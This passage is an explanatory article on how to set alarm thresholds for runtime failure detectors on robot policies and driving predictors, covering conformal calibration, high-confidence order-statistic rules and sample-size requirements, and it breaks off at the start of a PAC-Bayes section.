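# Error-rate guarantees for runtime failure detectors, with and without held-out data

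## What a failure detector does and what its two error rates mean

A runtime failure detector, or runtime monitor, is a program that watches a learned component while it runs and raises an alarm when the component seems to be failing. The component might be a robot policy, which turns camera images into movements, or a trajectory predictor, which forecasts where nearby cars and pedestrians will go. Engineers train these components on data, and nobody can foresee everything the components will do with inputs that the training data did not cover. The correct outputs are also unavailable during deployment, as Rahman, Corke and Dayoub note in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021).

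A detector must infer failure from indirect signs, and it makes two kinds of mistakes. It may interrupt a run that would have succeeded, or raise no alarm in a run that fails. How often it makes each mistake depends on the threshold, the score at which it raises an alarm. Most of the theory is about how to choose the threshold so that a stated error rate holds.

### The parts of a detector

In a robot arm that puts cups on a shelf, the monitored component is the arm's policy. While the arm moves, the detector computes a score, a single number meant to be low in normal operation and high when something is wrong. Once the score passes the threshold, the detector raises an alarm, which triggers a fallback. In this example, the fallback is to stop the arm.

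There are many ways to build the score. Many policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap in time. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) measures how much consecutive plans differ where they overlap and adds up the differences as the run goes on. An arm that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right soon gets a high score. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model on successful demonstrations of surgical tasks. Its score is high when the camera view a few frames later does not fit what the model predicts from the preceding views and the commanded movements.

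The fallback matters as much as the score. An alarm can hand control to a simpler but safer system, hand it to a human operator, or put the robot into a fail-safe mode. None of these is automatically safe. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) gives the example of a delivery drone that lands whenever its vision fails, and may come down in trees or on a road. The paper's controller constrains the drone's ordinary flight, before any alarm, so that it always has a route to a safe landing area.

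How much an alarm can achieve also depends on the fallback. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) took 66 failed runs of a simulated robot arm, restored the simulator to saved moments in each run and tried again from there. A moment counted as recoverable if the estimated chance of finishing the task from it was at least one half. 14 of the 66 runs contained a recoverable moment when the policy carried on as before, compared with 33 when the arm first performed a scripted manoeuvre (pause, let go of any held object, pull back).

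### False alarms, missed failures and the threshold

The two error rates are conditional probabilities. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability of an alarm given that the run is a success, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the probability of no alarm given that the run is a failure:

FPR = P(alarm | success)

FNR = P(no alarm | failure)

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of failures that the detector catches, so TPR = 1 − FNR. If the arm succeeds in 1,000 runs and fails in 10, the FPR is a fraction of the 1,000 successes and the FNR is a fraction of the 10 failures. A run counts as a success if it would have succeeded without interference, which nobody can observe once the arm has stopped. To measure the rates, researchers therefore record the alarms but let each run finish, then check the outcome.

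Papers differ on what counts as catching a failure. Agia and colleagues count an alarm at any moment of a failed run. Sinha and colleagues count an alarm only if it comes no later than the first moment at which the monitored component's error exceeds a set tolerance. A detector can catch most failures by the first definition and still raise its alarms late. One simple detector that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested measures how long the arm has gone without moving appreciably. It raised an alarm in 87.9% of the failed runs, but on average not until step 133 of 220. Among the failures that had a recoverable moment, the last such moment came at a median of step 44 if the policy carried on, or step 64 with the scripted manoeuvre. The detector's TPR of 88% is therefore little guide to how many failures an operator could have prevented.

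Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Suppose someone has recorded 100 successful and 20 failed runs of the cup-placing arm and tries three thresholds on them (the numbers are invented):

| Threshold | Alarms in 100 successes | Alarms in 20 failures | FPR | TPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 19 | 30% | 95% | 5% |
| 20 | 5 | 16 | 5% | 80% | 20% |
| 30 | 1 | 9 | 1% | 45% | 55% |

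Each row gives one point on a graph with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical. The points for all possible thresholds form the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the detector never raises an alarm, and ends at the top right, where it always does. A score unrelated to failure gives the diagonal between these corners, and a better score bends the curve towards the top left. The area under the curve (AUROC) is a common one-number summary. Huang and colleagues report that their surgical detector caught 95.6% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, which is a single point on its ROC curve.

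The two corners also show why a guarantee on one rate means little by itself, since a useless detector can meet it without any data. A detector that never raises an alarm has an FPR of zero, and one that raises an alarm in every run has an FNR of zero.

### Per step or per run

An error rate needs a unit, such as a time step or a whole run. Suppose the detector on the arm has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each time step, and a run lasts 100 steps. If the steps were independent, the chance of no false alarm during a successful run would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the detector would stop more than 99% of the runs that were going well.

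Real steps are not independent, because consecutive camera images are nearly identical and so are their scores. This dependence lowers the false-alarm rate per run by an unknown amount. The rate can be anywhere from 5%, if the false alarms always occur together in the same few runs, to 100%, if they are spread out. Adding up the rates of all the steps gives an upper limit, because the chance of at least one false alarm never exceeds that sum, whatever the dependence. To keep the rate per run at or below 5% this way, each of the 100 steps can have a rate of only 0.05%. The resulting threshold is usually far too high, so the detector misses failures that it would catch with a lower one.

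The usual solution is to reduce each run to its highest score. An alarm goes off during a run if and only if that score exceeds the threshold, so it is enough to control the highest score. Huang and colleagues do this, and so does *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026). In the detector of Agia and colleagues, the score is a running total that never falls, so the final value is the highest. Their FPR is therefore the probability of an alarm at any point during a successful run.

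For daily tests that continue indefinitely, *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) defines the error rate as the probability of at least one false alarm within a moving window, such as any 30 days. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) bounds the probability that a false alarm has occurred by each time step, as well as over the whole episode, which shows how the risk builds up during the episode.

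At a false-alarm rate of 5% per run, an arm that completes 200 successful runs a day stops needlessly about ten times a day. Using more than one detector can raise the rate. Huang and colleagues score two camera views separately, and their guarantee holds for each view, so an operator who halts the robot when either view raises an alarm could see up to twice the stated rate.

### Three meanings of failure

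So far a run has counted as a failure when the cup does not end up on the shelf. The literature also uses the word for an input unlike the training data or a wrong output from the monitored component, or builds detectors that treat these as failures. A detector can be excellent at finding one of the three and poor at finding another, so the usefulness of a guaranteed FNR depends on how failure is defined.

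Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs that are unlike a component's training data. Using it for safety assumes that the component works on familiar inputs and fails on unfamiliar ones. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption by simulating a perfect detector of unfamiliar images on 27 datasets, with two image classifiers for each. Even when the unfamiliar images showed kinds of object that the classifier had no label for, the detector usually missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because the classifier also got familiar images wrong. It missed more when the images were altered or deliberately manipulated. The detector also often rejected images that the classifier got right. At one level of added brightness, a classifier's accuracy fell by about 13% but stayed above 80%, so a detector that rejected every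 brightened image would mostly have rejected correct answers.

A wrong output does not always harm the task. If a self-driving car's trajectory predictor misjudges a pedestrian who is walking away from the road, the car drives on as before. For such cars, *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (2024) distinguishes errors of the predictor from errors that spoil the whole system's decisions. Whether an error matters also depends on the task. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) compares two models of the same small simulated world, with equal amounts of noise but in different yes-or-no features. Both scored 0.97 on one task. In another task, one of those features determined which of two places was the goal and which was a hazard. The model with noise in that feature scored only 0.82, although its total error was slightly smaller than that of the other model, which still scored 0.97.

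An alarm can therefore be correct under one definition and false under another. In the experiments of Sinha and colleagues, a simulated aircraft taxied down a runway, using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. They defined a fault as an estimate more than 7 degrees or 1.3 metres off, and by that standard their detector raised almost no false alarms. Of the runs in which it braked the aircraft, somewhat over 80% would have ended in the aircraft failing without the braking. The remaining stops were mostly responses to a faulty estimate, but they weren't needed to keep the aircraft on the runway.

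Task completion is the natural standard for judging robot policies. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) defines failure as not completing the task. He argues that a policy's failures develop over a run from several errors that are related in time, and that methods that judge each input or output separately do not fully capture them.

### What a guarantee assumes and what it promises

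Guaranteeing an error rate for future runs from recorded ones requires assuming that the two are alike in some sense. The standard assumption is exchangeability, which means that reordering the scores, recorded and new, does not change their joint probability. The new run is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 19 recorded successes, one new success and no ties, the new run has exactly a 1 in 20 chance of having the highest score. Conformal prediction, a method that turns such ranks into thresholds, relies on this fact and assumes nothing else about how the scores are distributed.

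Independent runs from one unchanging source are exchangeable. Exchangeability is a slightly weaker assumption than independence. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck, for example, are exchangeable even though each card changes the odds for the next. Time steps within a run are generally not exchangeable, because their order matters. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) points out that whole runs can still be exchangeable, which is a second reason to reduce each run to one number. The paper also lists what breaks the assumption in practice, including worn hardware, drifting sensors and operators who change their habits. If the arm's gripper has worn down since the recordings, the old scores can no longer be used to establish what a normal score is.

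A bound on the FPR holds only if new successes are exchangeable with the recorded ones, and a bound on the FNR holds only if the same is true of failures. TheSECOND condition is harder to meet because failures are scarce and researchers often have to produce them on purpose. Huang and colleagues evaluated their detector on 320 failed runs, of which 230 were induced, for example by overriding the gripper or adding drops of blood to the image. The mixture of failures in an operating theatre may be different.

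Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues show how far a false-alarm rate can drift from its target. They chose thresholds on one set of runs, aiming for 5% false alarms, and then measured the rate on other runs. The detector that counts time without movement had a rate of 7.25% with one policy. Another detector, which reads the policy's internal activity, averaged 26.5%. It was tested on held-out tasks, which probably explains much of the gap.

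Even under exchangeability, guarantees come in two strengths. If 100 workshops with identical robot arms each record their own calibration runs and set their own thresholds, their false-alarm rates can differ by chance. An average-case, or marginal, guarantee of 5% limits the average false-alarm rate over the workshops. It allows 90 of them to have a rate of 3% and the other ten a rate of 23%. In those ten, the arm stops in almost a quarter of good runs, even though the 5% guarantee is valid.

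A high-confidence guarantee applies to the particular threshold a workshop has calculated. It has two numbers, the error rate α and the permitted chance δ that the calibration data were misleading. With α = 5% and δ = 10%, each workshop has at least a 90% chance of getting a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is no more than 5%. On average, then, at most ten of the 100 workshops would exceed 5%, and the guarantee doesn't limit by how much. This stronger guarantee usually requires a higher threshold for the same recordings, so the detector misses more failures. Neither kind of guarantee covers every subset of runs, so the arm's false-alarm rate may be within 5% overall but much higher in poor light.

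### How many alarms are real

The person who has to respond to an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be genuine. This is the positive predictive value (PPV), the probability of a failure given an alarm. Neither error rate supplies it, because it also depends on how often failures occur. If p is the share of runs that fail, then

PPV = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

Suppose the arm fails in 1% of its runs, and the detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. In 1,000 runs, the detector catches 9 of the 10 failures and interrupts about 50 of the 990 successes. Only 9 of about 59 alarms are real, a PPV of about 15%. If the arm failed in 20% of its runs, the same detector with the same threshold would have a PPV of 82%. At a 1% failure rate, the FPR would have to drop to about 0.9% for even half of the alarms to be real. If a team improves its policy so that it fails less often, a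 smaller share of alarms from the same detector will be real.

The detector that counts time without movement had more favourable conditions, since the two policies on which Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues mainly tested it failed in 13.7% and 11.4% of runs. Their figures imply a PPV of about 66% for the first policy and 49% for the second. But stopping and resetting the arm at every alarm was still worse than ignoring the alarms. With the first policy, the false-alarm rate was 7.25%, and it would have had to be below 1.01% for stopping to be worthwhile. The alarms came late, so a correct one saved only the rest of a run that would have timed out anyway, while a false one led to a reset and a whole new attempt. All the failures in these simulations were timeouts. Where a failure can break the cup or injure someone, a correct alarm is worth much more, and a higher false-alarm rate may be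 acceptable.

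## Bounding false alarms with recorded successes

A false alarm can only occur in a run that would have succeeded, so recordings of successful runs are enough to limit the false alarm rate. This avoids the need to produce failures on purpose, which can endanger a robot and its surroundings (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025, *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*). The standard method is split conformal calibration, the simplest form of conformal prediction. It is called "split" because the runs used to set the threshold are kept separate from the detector's training data.

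### From sorted scores to a threshold

For a target false-alarm rate α, calibrating the detector on the cup-placing arm takes four steps.

1. Record n successful runs that played no part in training the detector.
2. Reduce each run to its highest score.
3. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest.
4. Set the threshold at the score with rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

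With 100 recorded successes and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 95.95, which rounds up to 96. The threshold is therefore the 96th-lowest score, and four of the recorded runs score above it.

To see why this works, add the highest score of a new successful run to the sorted list. If the runs are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places. It exceeds the threshold exactly when it takes one of the top n + 1 − k places, so

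P(alarm | success) = (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The inequality holds because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). In the example the probability is 5/101, or 4.95%, and ties could only lower it. The proof does not assume that the scores are related to failure, so the same guarantee holds even for a useless score.

The "+ 1" accounts for the new run. Without it, the threshold would be the 95th of the 100 recorded scores. Five recorded runs lie above that score, so a new run can land in any of six places above it, which gives a false-alarm rate of 6/101, or 5.9%. The rate exceeds the target by more when there are few recordings. With ten successes and a target of 10%, the ninth score would give a rate of 2/11, or 18%.

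A finite threshold also requires a minimum number of recorded successes, because the rank k cannot be larger than n. A 5% target needs at least 19 successes and a 1% target needs at least 99. With fewer, only an infinite threshold meets the guarantee for every possible distribution of scores, so the detector never raises an alarm.

Some monitors compute two scores and calibrate a threshold for each. FIPER (Römer and colleagues) measures how unfamiliar the policy's input is and how widely the policy's proposed movements are scattered. It raises an alarm only when both scores are above their thresholds. The combined false-alarm rate cannot exceed the rate for either score alone, so the bound remains α. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) instead raises an alarm when either of two scores crosses its threshold. One score is based on the current camera image, and the other on the predicted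 result of the robot's next movements. The overall bound is then the sum of the two limits, as it is for the two camera views of Huang and colleagues. To guarantee 5% overall, each threshold could have a target of 2.5%, which requires at least 39 recorded successes.

### Thresholds that change during a run

A normal run can have high scores in one phase and low scores in another. Suppose the arm's score averages 2 while it carries the cup and 12 while it lets go. A constant threshold has to be above the normal peaks of the second phase, so it might be 20. A jump to 9 while the arm is carrying the cup would then raise no alarm, even though successful runs never come near 9 in that phase.

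A functional conformal band is a threshold that follows the normal course of the score. To build one, engineers divide the recorded successes into two groups. From the first group they calculate the average score μ(t) at each time step t and a measure of spread, s(t). For every run in the second group they then find the largest deviation above the average, in units of the spread:

D = max over t of (score(t) − μ(t)) / s(t)

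They sort these values and set c to the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is now the size of the second group. The detector raises an alarm at step t if the score is above μ(t) + c·s(t). If c is 2.5 and the spread is 1 while the arm carries the cup and 3 while it lets go, the thresholds for the two phases are 4.5 and 19.5, so the score of 9 now sets off an alarm.

The proof is the same as before. A new success crosses the band at some step exactly when its D is greater than c, and D is a single number per run, as the highest score was. Computing μ and s from only the first group keeps the second group exchangeable with the new run, but the first group no longer counts towards n.

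Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, use such a band in their detector, FAIL-Detect. They tested one version of s(t) that is the same at every step. They also tested one that equals the largest deviation at each step among the first group, leaving out the most extreme runs. Römer and colleagues use the absolute deviation in D, so runs with unusually low scores also widen their band. Both papers describe c as the plain 1 − α quantile, without the "+ 1". Omitting it makes almost no difference with hundreds of runs, but it matters with ten.

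Xu and colleagues replaced the constant threshold on an existing score with a band, a threshold that changes during the run. The score, STAC, comes from Agia and colleagues and adds up the disagreement between consecutive plans. In a simulated task where an arm puts a square nut on a peg, successful runs lasted 151 steps on average. The average detection time was step 352 with the constant threshold and step 119 with the band. The band detected failures earlier in all eight test settings. An accuracy measure that combines the TPR with the share of successful runs that raised no alarm improved in five of the eight settings and fell in the other three, in one case from 0.26 to 0.05.

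The constant threshold was so late because a running total keeps growing for as long as the run lasts, and failed runs usually last longest. Römer and colleagues conclude from their own experiments with running totals that the method detects failed runs mainly by their length. An operator could do much the same by timing the run. Römer and colleagues instead add up the score over a sliding window of recent steps.

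Recent monitors have mostly adopted bands. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* that a fixed threshold ignores how failure scores naturally change over a run. But a band assumes that successful runs follow a similar timetable. If the arm loses its grip on a cup and picks it up on the second attempt, everything after that happens later than usual, and the score may cross the band even though the run succeeds. Römer and colleagues suggest a constant threshold for tasks that a policy can complete on several timetables. Liu and colleagues tried aligning runs by step number, by the fraction of the run completed, and by a fixed number of stages. The average used for a band is also hard to estimate at steps that few recorded runs reach.

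Unlike a band, a separate threshold for each step limits the false-alarm rate per step but not per run. Römer and colleagues tested this simpler kind of threshold alongside the band and state that their guarantee does not cover it.

### Target rates and measured rates

FIPER's evaluation is the clearest test of whether these guarantees hold in practice. Römer and colleagues calibrated the detector on 50 successes for each of three simulated tasks and ten for each of two real-world tasks. They averaged the results over ten target false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%, which average 5.5%.

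| Threshold | Guaranteed under exchangeability? | False-alarm rate | Failures caught | Average time of alarm in caught failures (share of maximum run length) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Yes | 13% | 59% | 45% |
| Band | Yes | 16% | 72% | 47% |
| Separate for each step | No | 35% | 91% | 30% |

Both conformal thresholds raised false alarms at more than twice the average target rate. FIPER's best overall results, including detecting over 90% of failures, come from the third threshold, which has no guarantee and interrupted about a third of the successful runs.

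The excess may have more than one cause. About 70% of the test runs took place under altered conditions that the guarantee does not cover, such as blocks of a different size or a rope in a new starting position. The same successes were also used both to train the part of FIPER that recognises unfamiliar inputs and to calibrate its threshold. A model usually assigns lower unfamiliarity scores to its training data than to new data, which would make the threshold too low. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that the proof requires separate data for training and calibration, and suggest that using separate data or recording more runs might reduce the excess.

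A third reason is the small number of recordings. With ten successes, the rank rule gives a finite threshold for the 10% target but not for the stricter ones, since even a 9% target requires rank 11. Any finite threshold for those stricter targets on the two real tasks therefore has no conformal guarantee, even if the rope stays the same.

The individual scores suggest which reason matters most. The score for unfamiliar inputs had a false-alarm rate of 55% when used alone with a constant conformal threshold. STAC, which Römer and colleagues ran on the same tasks for comparison, had a rate of 17%. STAC needs no training, so its excess false alarms cannot come from using the data twice. Changed conditions are the likelier cause, perhaps together with the small samples. FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores cross their thresholds, so its overall rate leaves out many of the individual scores'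 false alarms. When an alarm from either score was enough, the false-alarm rate was 57% with constant thresholds and 82% with bands, although the two targets add up to an average limit of 11%.

FAIL-Detect used far more data in simulation. For a policy that generates movements quickly, Xu and colleagues set the width of the band with 523 to 693 successes per task and calculated the average with another 224 to 296. For a slower policy, they set the width with 70 to 90 successes, and on real robots with only 10 to 23.

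Xu and colleagues' bands worked well in simulation even when the camera moved up 10 centimetres mid-run. On the real robots, some changes had a much greater effect. The tests included a towel that started out crumpled with a spatula beside it, and a green towel instead of the usual white one. Bands calibrated under the original conditions then marked most runs as failures, and for some scores the false-alarm rate approached 100%. They also varied the target from 1% to 20% for one score and found no value that was best everywhere. In one simulated assembly task, the looser target was better under normal conditions and the stricter one was better after the camera moved.

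The evidence is more favourable for the detector of Park and colleagues, which monitors vision-language-action models (policies that take a written instruction as well as camera images). They trained the detector on successful and failed runs and calibrated a band on separate successes, with target false-alarm rates of 15%, 20% and 25%. Their main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and 1 − FPR. Because the TPR cannot exceed 100%, balanced accuracy also gives an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. On a real robot arm, balanced accuracy was between 0.914 and 0.972 in four sets of tests, two of which used tasks that were not in the training data. The average false-alarm rate was therefore at most about 17% in each set, below the average target of 20%. For unseen tasks in one of the simulations, balanced accuracy was 0.834, which only shows that the rate was at most about 33%.

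### What "on average" hides

Even with exchangeability and separate data, conformal calibration guarantees the false-alarm rate only on average. Suppose again that 100 workshops with identical arms each record 100 successes and set their thresholds at the 96th score. Each workshop's threshold then has its own false-alarm rate, which the workshop could learn exactly only by running the arm indefinitely. If the scores are independent and have no ties, we should expect about 44 of the 100 rates to be above 5%.

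Let q be the score that exactly 5% of all successful runs would exceed. A workshop's true rate is above 5% if its threshold is below q. Since the threshold is the 96th of 100 scores, this happens when at least 96 of the recorded runs fall below q, or in other words when at most four exceed it. If the runs are independent, each has a 5% chance of exceeding q, and the number that do so follows a binomial distribution. The chance of four or fewer is

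P(Binomial(100, 0.05) ≤ 4) ≈ 43.6%

So about 44 of the 100 workshops have a detector with a false-alarm rate above 5%, even though they all followed the method correctly. This calculation requires the runs to be independent, not just exchangeable.

The same reasoning gives the whole distribution of true rates. If the score is continuous and the threshold is at rank k of n, the true false-alarm rate follows a Beta(n + 1 − k, k) distribution, here Beta(5, 96). Its mean is 5/101, the 4.95% found earlier, and its standard deviation is 2.1 percentage points. About 9% of workshops have a true rate above 8%, and about 2% have one above 10%.

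With 1,000 recorded successes, the standard deviation of the false-alarm rate falls to 0.7 percentage points, but just under half of the workshops still exceed the 5% target, most of them only slightly. The excess can be much larger with small samples. If a workshop has ten successes and uses the highest score as its threshold, the average false-alarm rate is 9.1%, and there is an 11% chance that the true rate is above 20%.

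### A guarantee for the threshold in hand

A workshop has only one threshold, so it may prefer a high-confidence guarantee, which the Neyman–Pearson order-statistic rule provides. The rule is named after the Neyman–Pearson approach to testing, which keeps the rate of one kind of error below a set limit while minimizing the rate of the other. It uses the same sorted scores as conformal calibration and differs only in how the rank is chosen.

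The binomial argument gives the chance that a threshold at rank k has a true rate above α. It is the chance that at most n − k of the recorded runs exceed the score q that a share α of all successes would exceed. The rule picks the lowest rank k for which

P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ n − k) ≤ δ

where δ is the permitted chance of ending up with a bad threshold. Choosing the lowest such rank keeps the threshold as low as possible, so that the detector misses no more failures than necessary.

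For 100 successes, a 5% false-alarm rate and 95% confidence, the chance that at most one recorded run exceeds q is 3.7%, which is below the 5% chance of error that 95% confidence allows. The chance that at most two exceed it is 11.8%, which is too high, so the rule selects the 99th score instead of the 96th, which conformal calibration would select. The resulting false-alarm rate is about 2% on average, less than half the permitted 5%, but the detector misses any failure whose highest score lies between the two thresholds. With 1,000 successes, the difference is smaller. The rule selects the 962nd score, with an average false-alarm rate of 3.9%, and conformal calibration selects the 951st.

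The minimum number of recordings follows from the highest threshold available, which is the highest recorded score. This threshold is too low only if all n runs fall below q, and the probability of that is (1 − α)^n. The rule therefore requires

(1 − α)^n ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For α = 5% and δ = 5%, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the workshop needs at least 59 successes. With 58, the chance of a bad threshold would be 5.1%. Other targets need the following numbers:

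| Target false-alarm rate | Conformal, on average | 90% confidence | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 | 299 |

By this measure, the 50 simulated successes per task that Römer and colleagues recorded are slightly too few for a 5% rate. Even the highest of 50 scores gives only 92% confidence, and the highest of ten gives 40%. Xu and colleagues had enough simulated runs, including the 70 to 90 for the slower policy, but too few real-robot runs. The rule also works for bands, with the D values in place of the highest scores. The same binomial reasoning can put confidence bands around an ROC curve.

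### Missed failures and changed conditions

Neither rule uses recorded failures, so neither limits how many failures the detector misses. In experiments by Römer and colleagues, STAC's results varied widely between tasks, although the calibration method was the same. In a task where a robot pushes a chair under a table, it caught every failure and had a false-alarm rate of 25%. In a task where an arm sorts blocks into boxes, it caught 9% of failures and had a false-alarm rate of 14%, so an alarm was more likely in a successful run than in a failed one. The arm could often sort the blocks in more than one order. When the policy settled on one, its plans changed abruptly, and STAC treated this as a warning sign even though nothing was wrong.

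Recording more successes makes the false-alarm rate more certain and lets the threshold move closer to the permitted limit. But if failed runs have the same scores as successful ones, no threshold can separate them, however many successes are recorded.

The guarantee also does not apply to successes under conditions that the recordings do not represent. The high-confidence rule shares this limitation with the conformal rule, because its 95% confidence level covers only chance variation between sets of recordings from the same source.

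The direct remedy is to record new successes after each change. Xu and colleagues did this for their real-robot tasks, calibrating separate bands on successes from the altered conditions. But a policy tends to succeed less often when conditions change, so collecting the same number of successes takes more attempts. With the green towel, the robot completed the task in 40% of one set of 50 runs. At that rate, collecting the 14 successes Xu and colleagues used to calibrate that band would take about 35 attempts, and collecting 59 would take nearly 150.

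## Bounding missed failures with recorded failures

To limit how many failures a detector misses, engineers have to record failures and apply the ranking argument to them. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) does this for warning systems that rely on a forecast. In its main example, the system warns a driver that another car is about to come too close. A trajectory predictor forecasts where the surrounding cars will go, and the score is the predicted distance to the nearest one, with cars in the direction of travel counting as closer. Higher scores therefore mean more safety, whereas in the previous sections they meant more danger. A situation counts as unsafe if the real distance later falls below a set limit.

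### Ranking a new case among the unsafe ones

The method has four steps.

1. From the recorded situations, keep only those that turned out to be unsafe. Their number is |A|.
2. Calculate the score of each one from the forecast that the predictor made at the time.
3. Rank the new situation's score among them, from the least safe-looking (rank 1) to the safest-looking (rank |A| + 1), breaking ties at random.
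4. Raise an alarm if the rank is at most (1 − ε)(|A| + 1).

The detector therefore raises an alarm unless the new situation looks safer than nearly all of the recorded unsafe ones.

Suppose the new situation really is unsafe. If it is exchangeable with the recorded unsafe situations, it is equally likely to take any of the |A| + 1 ranks. The number of ranks that lead to an alarm is (1 − ε)(|A| + 1), rounded down, and rounding down removes less than one. At most ε(|A| + 1) + 1 ranks remain without an alarm. Dividing by the total number of ranks gives

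FNR = P(no alarm | unsafe) ≤ ε + 1/(|A| + 1)

A team that wants an FNR of at most 5% must therefore set ε to 5% minus 1/(|A| + 1). With 19 unsafe examples, ε is zero and the detector always raises an alarm. With 20, ε is just above zero, and the detector raises an alarm unless the new situation looks safer than all 20. An unsafe situation looks that safe with a probability of 1/21, or 4.8%. Counting the ranks exactly instead of using the bound lowers the minimum to 19 examples, the same as for successes.

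Luo and colleagues recommend about 1.5/α − 1 unsafe examples for a target rate α, or roughly 30 for 5%, because that many gave a low false-alarm rate in their experiments. The theorem does not explain this result. With 20 to 39 examples, their formula produces the same rule, under which the detector raises an alarm unless the new situation looks safer than every recorded one. A single unsafe situation that the predictor rated very safe therefore determines the threshold. Going from 20 to 30 examples lowers the FNR to 1/31, or 3.2%, but can only add false alarms. With 40 or more examples, the detector can ignore the safest-looking one.

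### Early results in driving and grasping

Luo and colleagues tested the driver warning on two recorded traffic datasets, nuScenes (952 scenes of 20 seconds) and Lyft (about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds). They drew one trajectory from each scene, because trajectories within a scene are related, and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data. The calibration sets contained 50 to 70 unsafe examples for nuScenes and about 50 for Lyft. The FNR never exceeded the bound and was within one or two percentage points of ε. On nuScenes, the FPR was well below 1%.

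In the grasping experiment, the score was a neural network's estimate of the probability that a gripper would pick up a synthetic object. With ε at 5%, the FNR was 5% and the FPR was 11%. With ε at 10%, they were 10% and 4%. When the researchers replaced the score with random numbers, the FNR still met its bound, which holds for any score, but the FPR rose to between 90% and 95%.

These early results come from recorded or synthetic data and existing prediction models. The same calibration has since been used in robot control. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses recorded movements that led to a spill to set the threshold at which a robot switches to a fallback controller.

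The bound is again an average over calibration sets, and the Lyft results show how much individual sets can differ. For ε = 4%, Luo and colleagues report that the FNR has a variance of 0.0019 over the 100 splits, which they consider very low. But this is a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, which is larger than ε. Chance alone would produce most of that spread if each split had about 50 unsafe examples for calibration and another 50 for testing.

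Luo and colleagues also take the low variance as evidence that missed failures do not cluster. But their experiment used only one trajectory per scene, so it could hardly have revealed clusters. Clustering matters little to a driver who may go years between dangerous situations, but it matters to a company with thousands of cars, because the bound allows many warnings to fail at once, for instance in the same snowstorm.

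The method ignores safe examples, so it does not matter how common failures are in the recordings. Luo and colleagues checked this by deleting safe examples from the calibration data, and the results changed little. Engineers can therefore provoke failures on purpose, as long as these resemble the failures that will occur in use.

### How many failures a high-confidence guarantee needs

Luo and colleagues argue that a high-confidence guarantee is much more expensive than an average one. By their account, it needs on the order of 1/α² unsafe examples (1/ε² in their notation), compared with 1/α for their own method. Their argument starts with a fixed threshold and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an observed average can be from the true one. With n independent unsafe examples and a probability of at least 1 − δ,

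true FNR ≤ observed FNR + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Even if the detector missed none of the recorded failures, the square root would have to be at most α. This requires n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2α²), or 600 failures for a 5% rate with 95% confidence.

The calculation is correct, but it only shows what Hoeffding's inequality requires. The order-statistic rule from the previous section, applied to failures, needs about ln(1/δ)/α:

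| Target FNR | Failures needed for 95% confidence, order-statistic rule | Failures needed for 95% confidence, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 150 |
| 5% | 59 | 600 |
| 1% | 299 | 14,979 |

The difference arises because the margin in Hoeffding's inequality is the same for every error rate, whereas the number of missed failures varies much more between samples when the true rate is 50% than when it is 1%. Luo and colleagues describe the inequality as the tightest possible apart from constant factors, which is true for rates near one half but not for the low rates that matter in a safety system.

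Catching 30 out of 30 failures does not prove an FNR below 5% with high confidence, since a detector with an FNR of exactly 5% would catch all 30 with a probability of 21%. Catching 59 out of 59 does prove it with 95% confidence. High confidence takes about three times as many failures as the average guarantee, and the failures must be independent.

A quadratic formula is more appropriate for estimating a threshold's error rate to within a margin ρ in either direction. *CompCPZ* (2026), a method for robots that follow verbal instructions, uses one to calculate how many examples are enough. For a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, the formula gives 18,445 examples. Setting an upper limit on missed failures is less demanding, because it doesn't matter how far below the limit the true rate is.

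### Training a detector and bounding its errors together

The methods so far take the score as given and choose only the threshold. Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, train a neural network to predict failures from camera images and use the same training data to bound its error. Their tool is PAC-Bayes theory, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct" and refers to high-confidence guarantees. Training produces a probability distribution over networks instead of a single network, and the robot draws one from it for each new environment. With a probability of at least 1 − δ over the N training environments,

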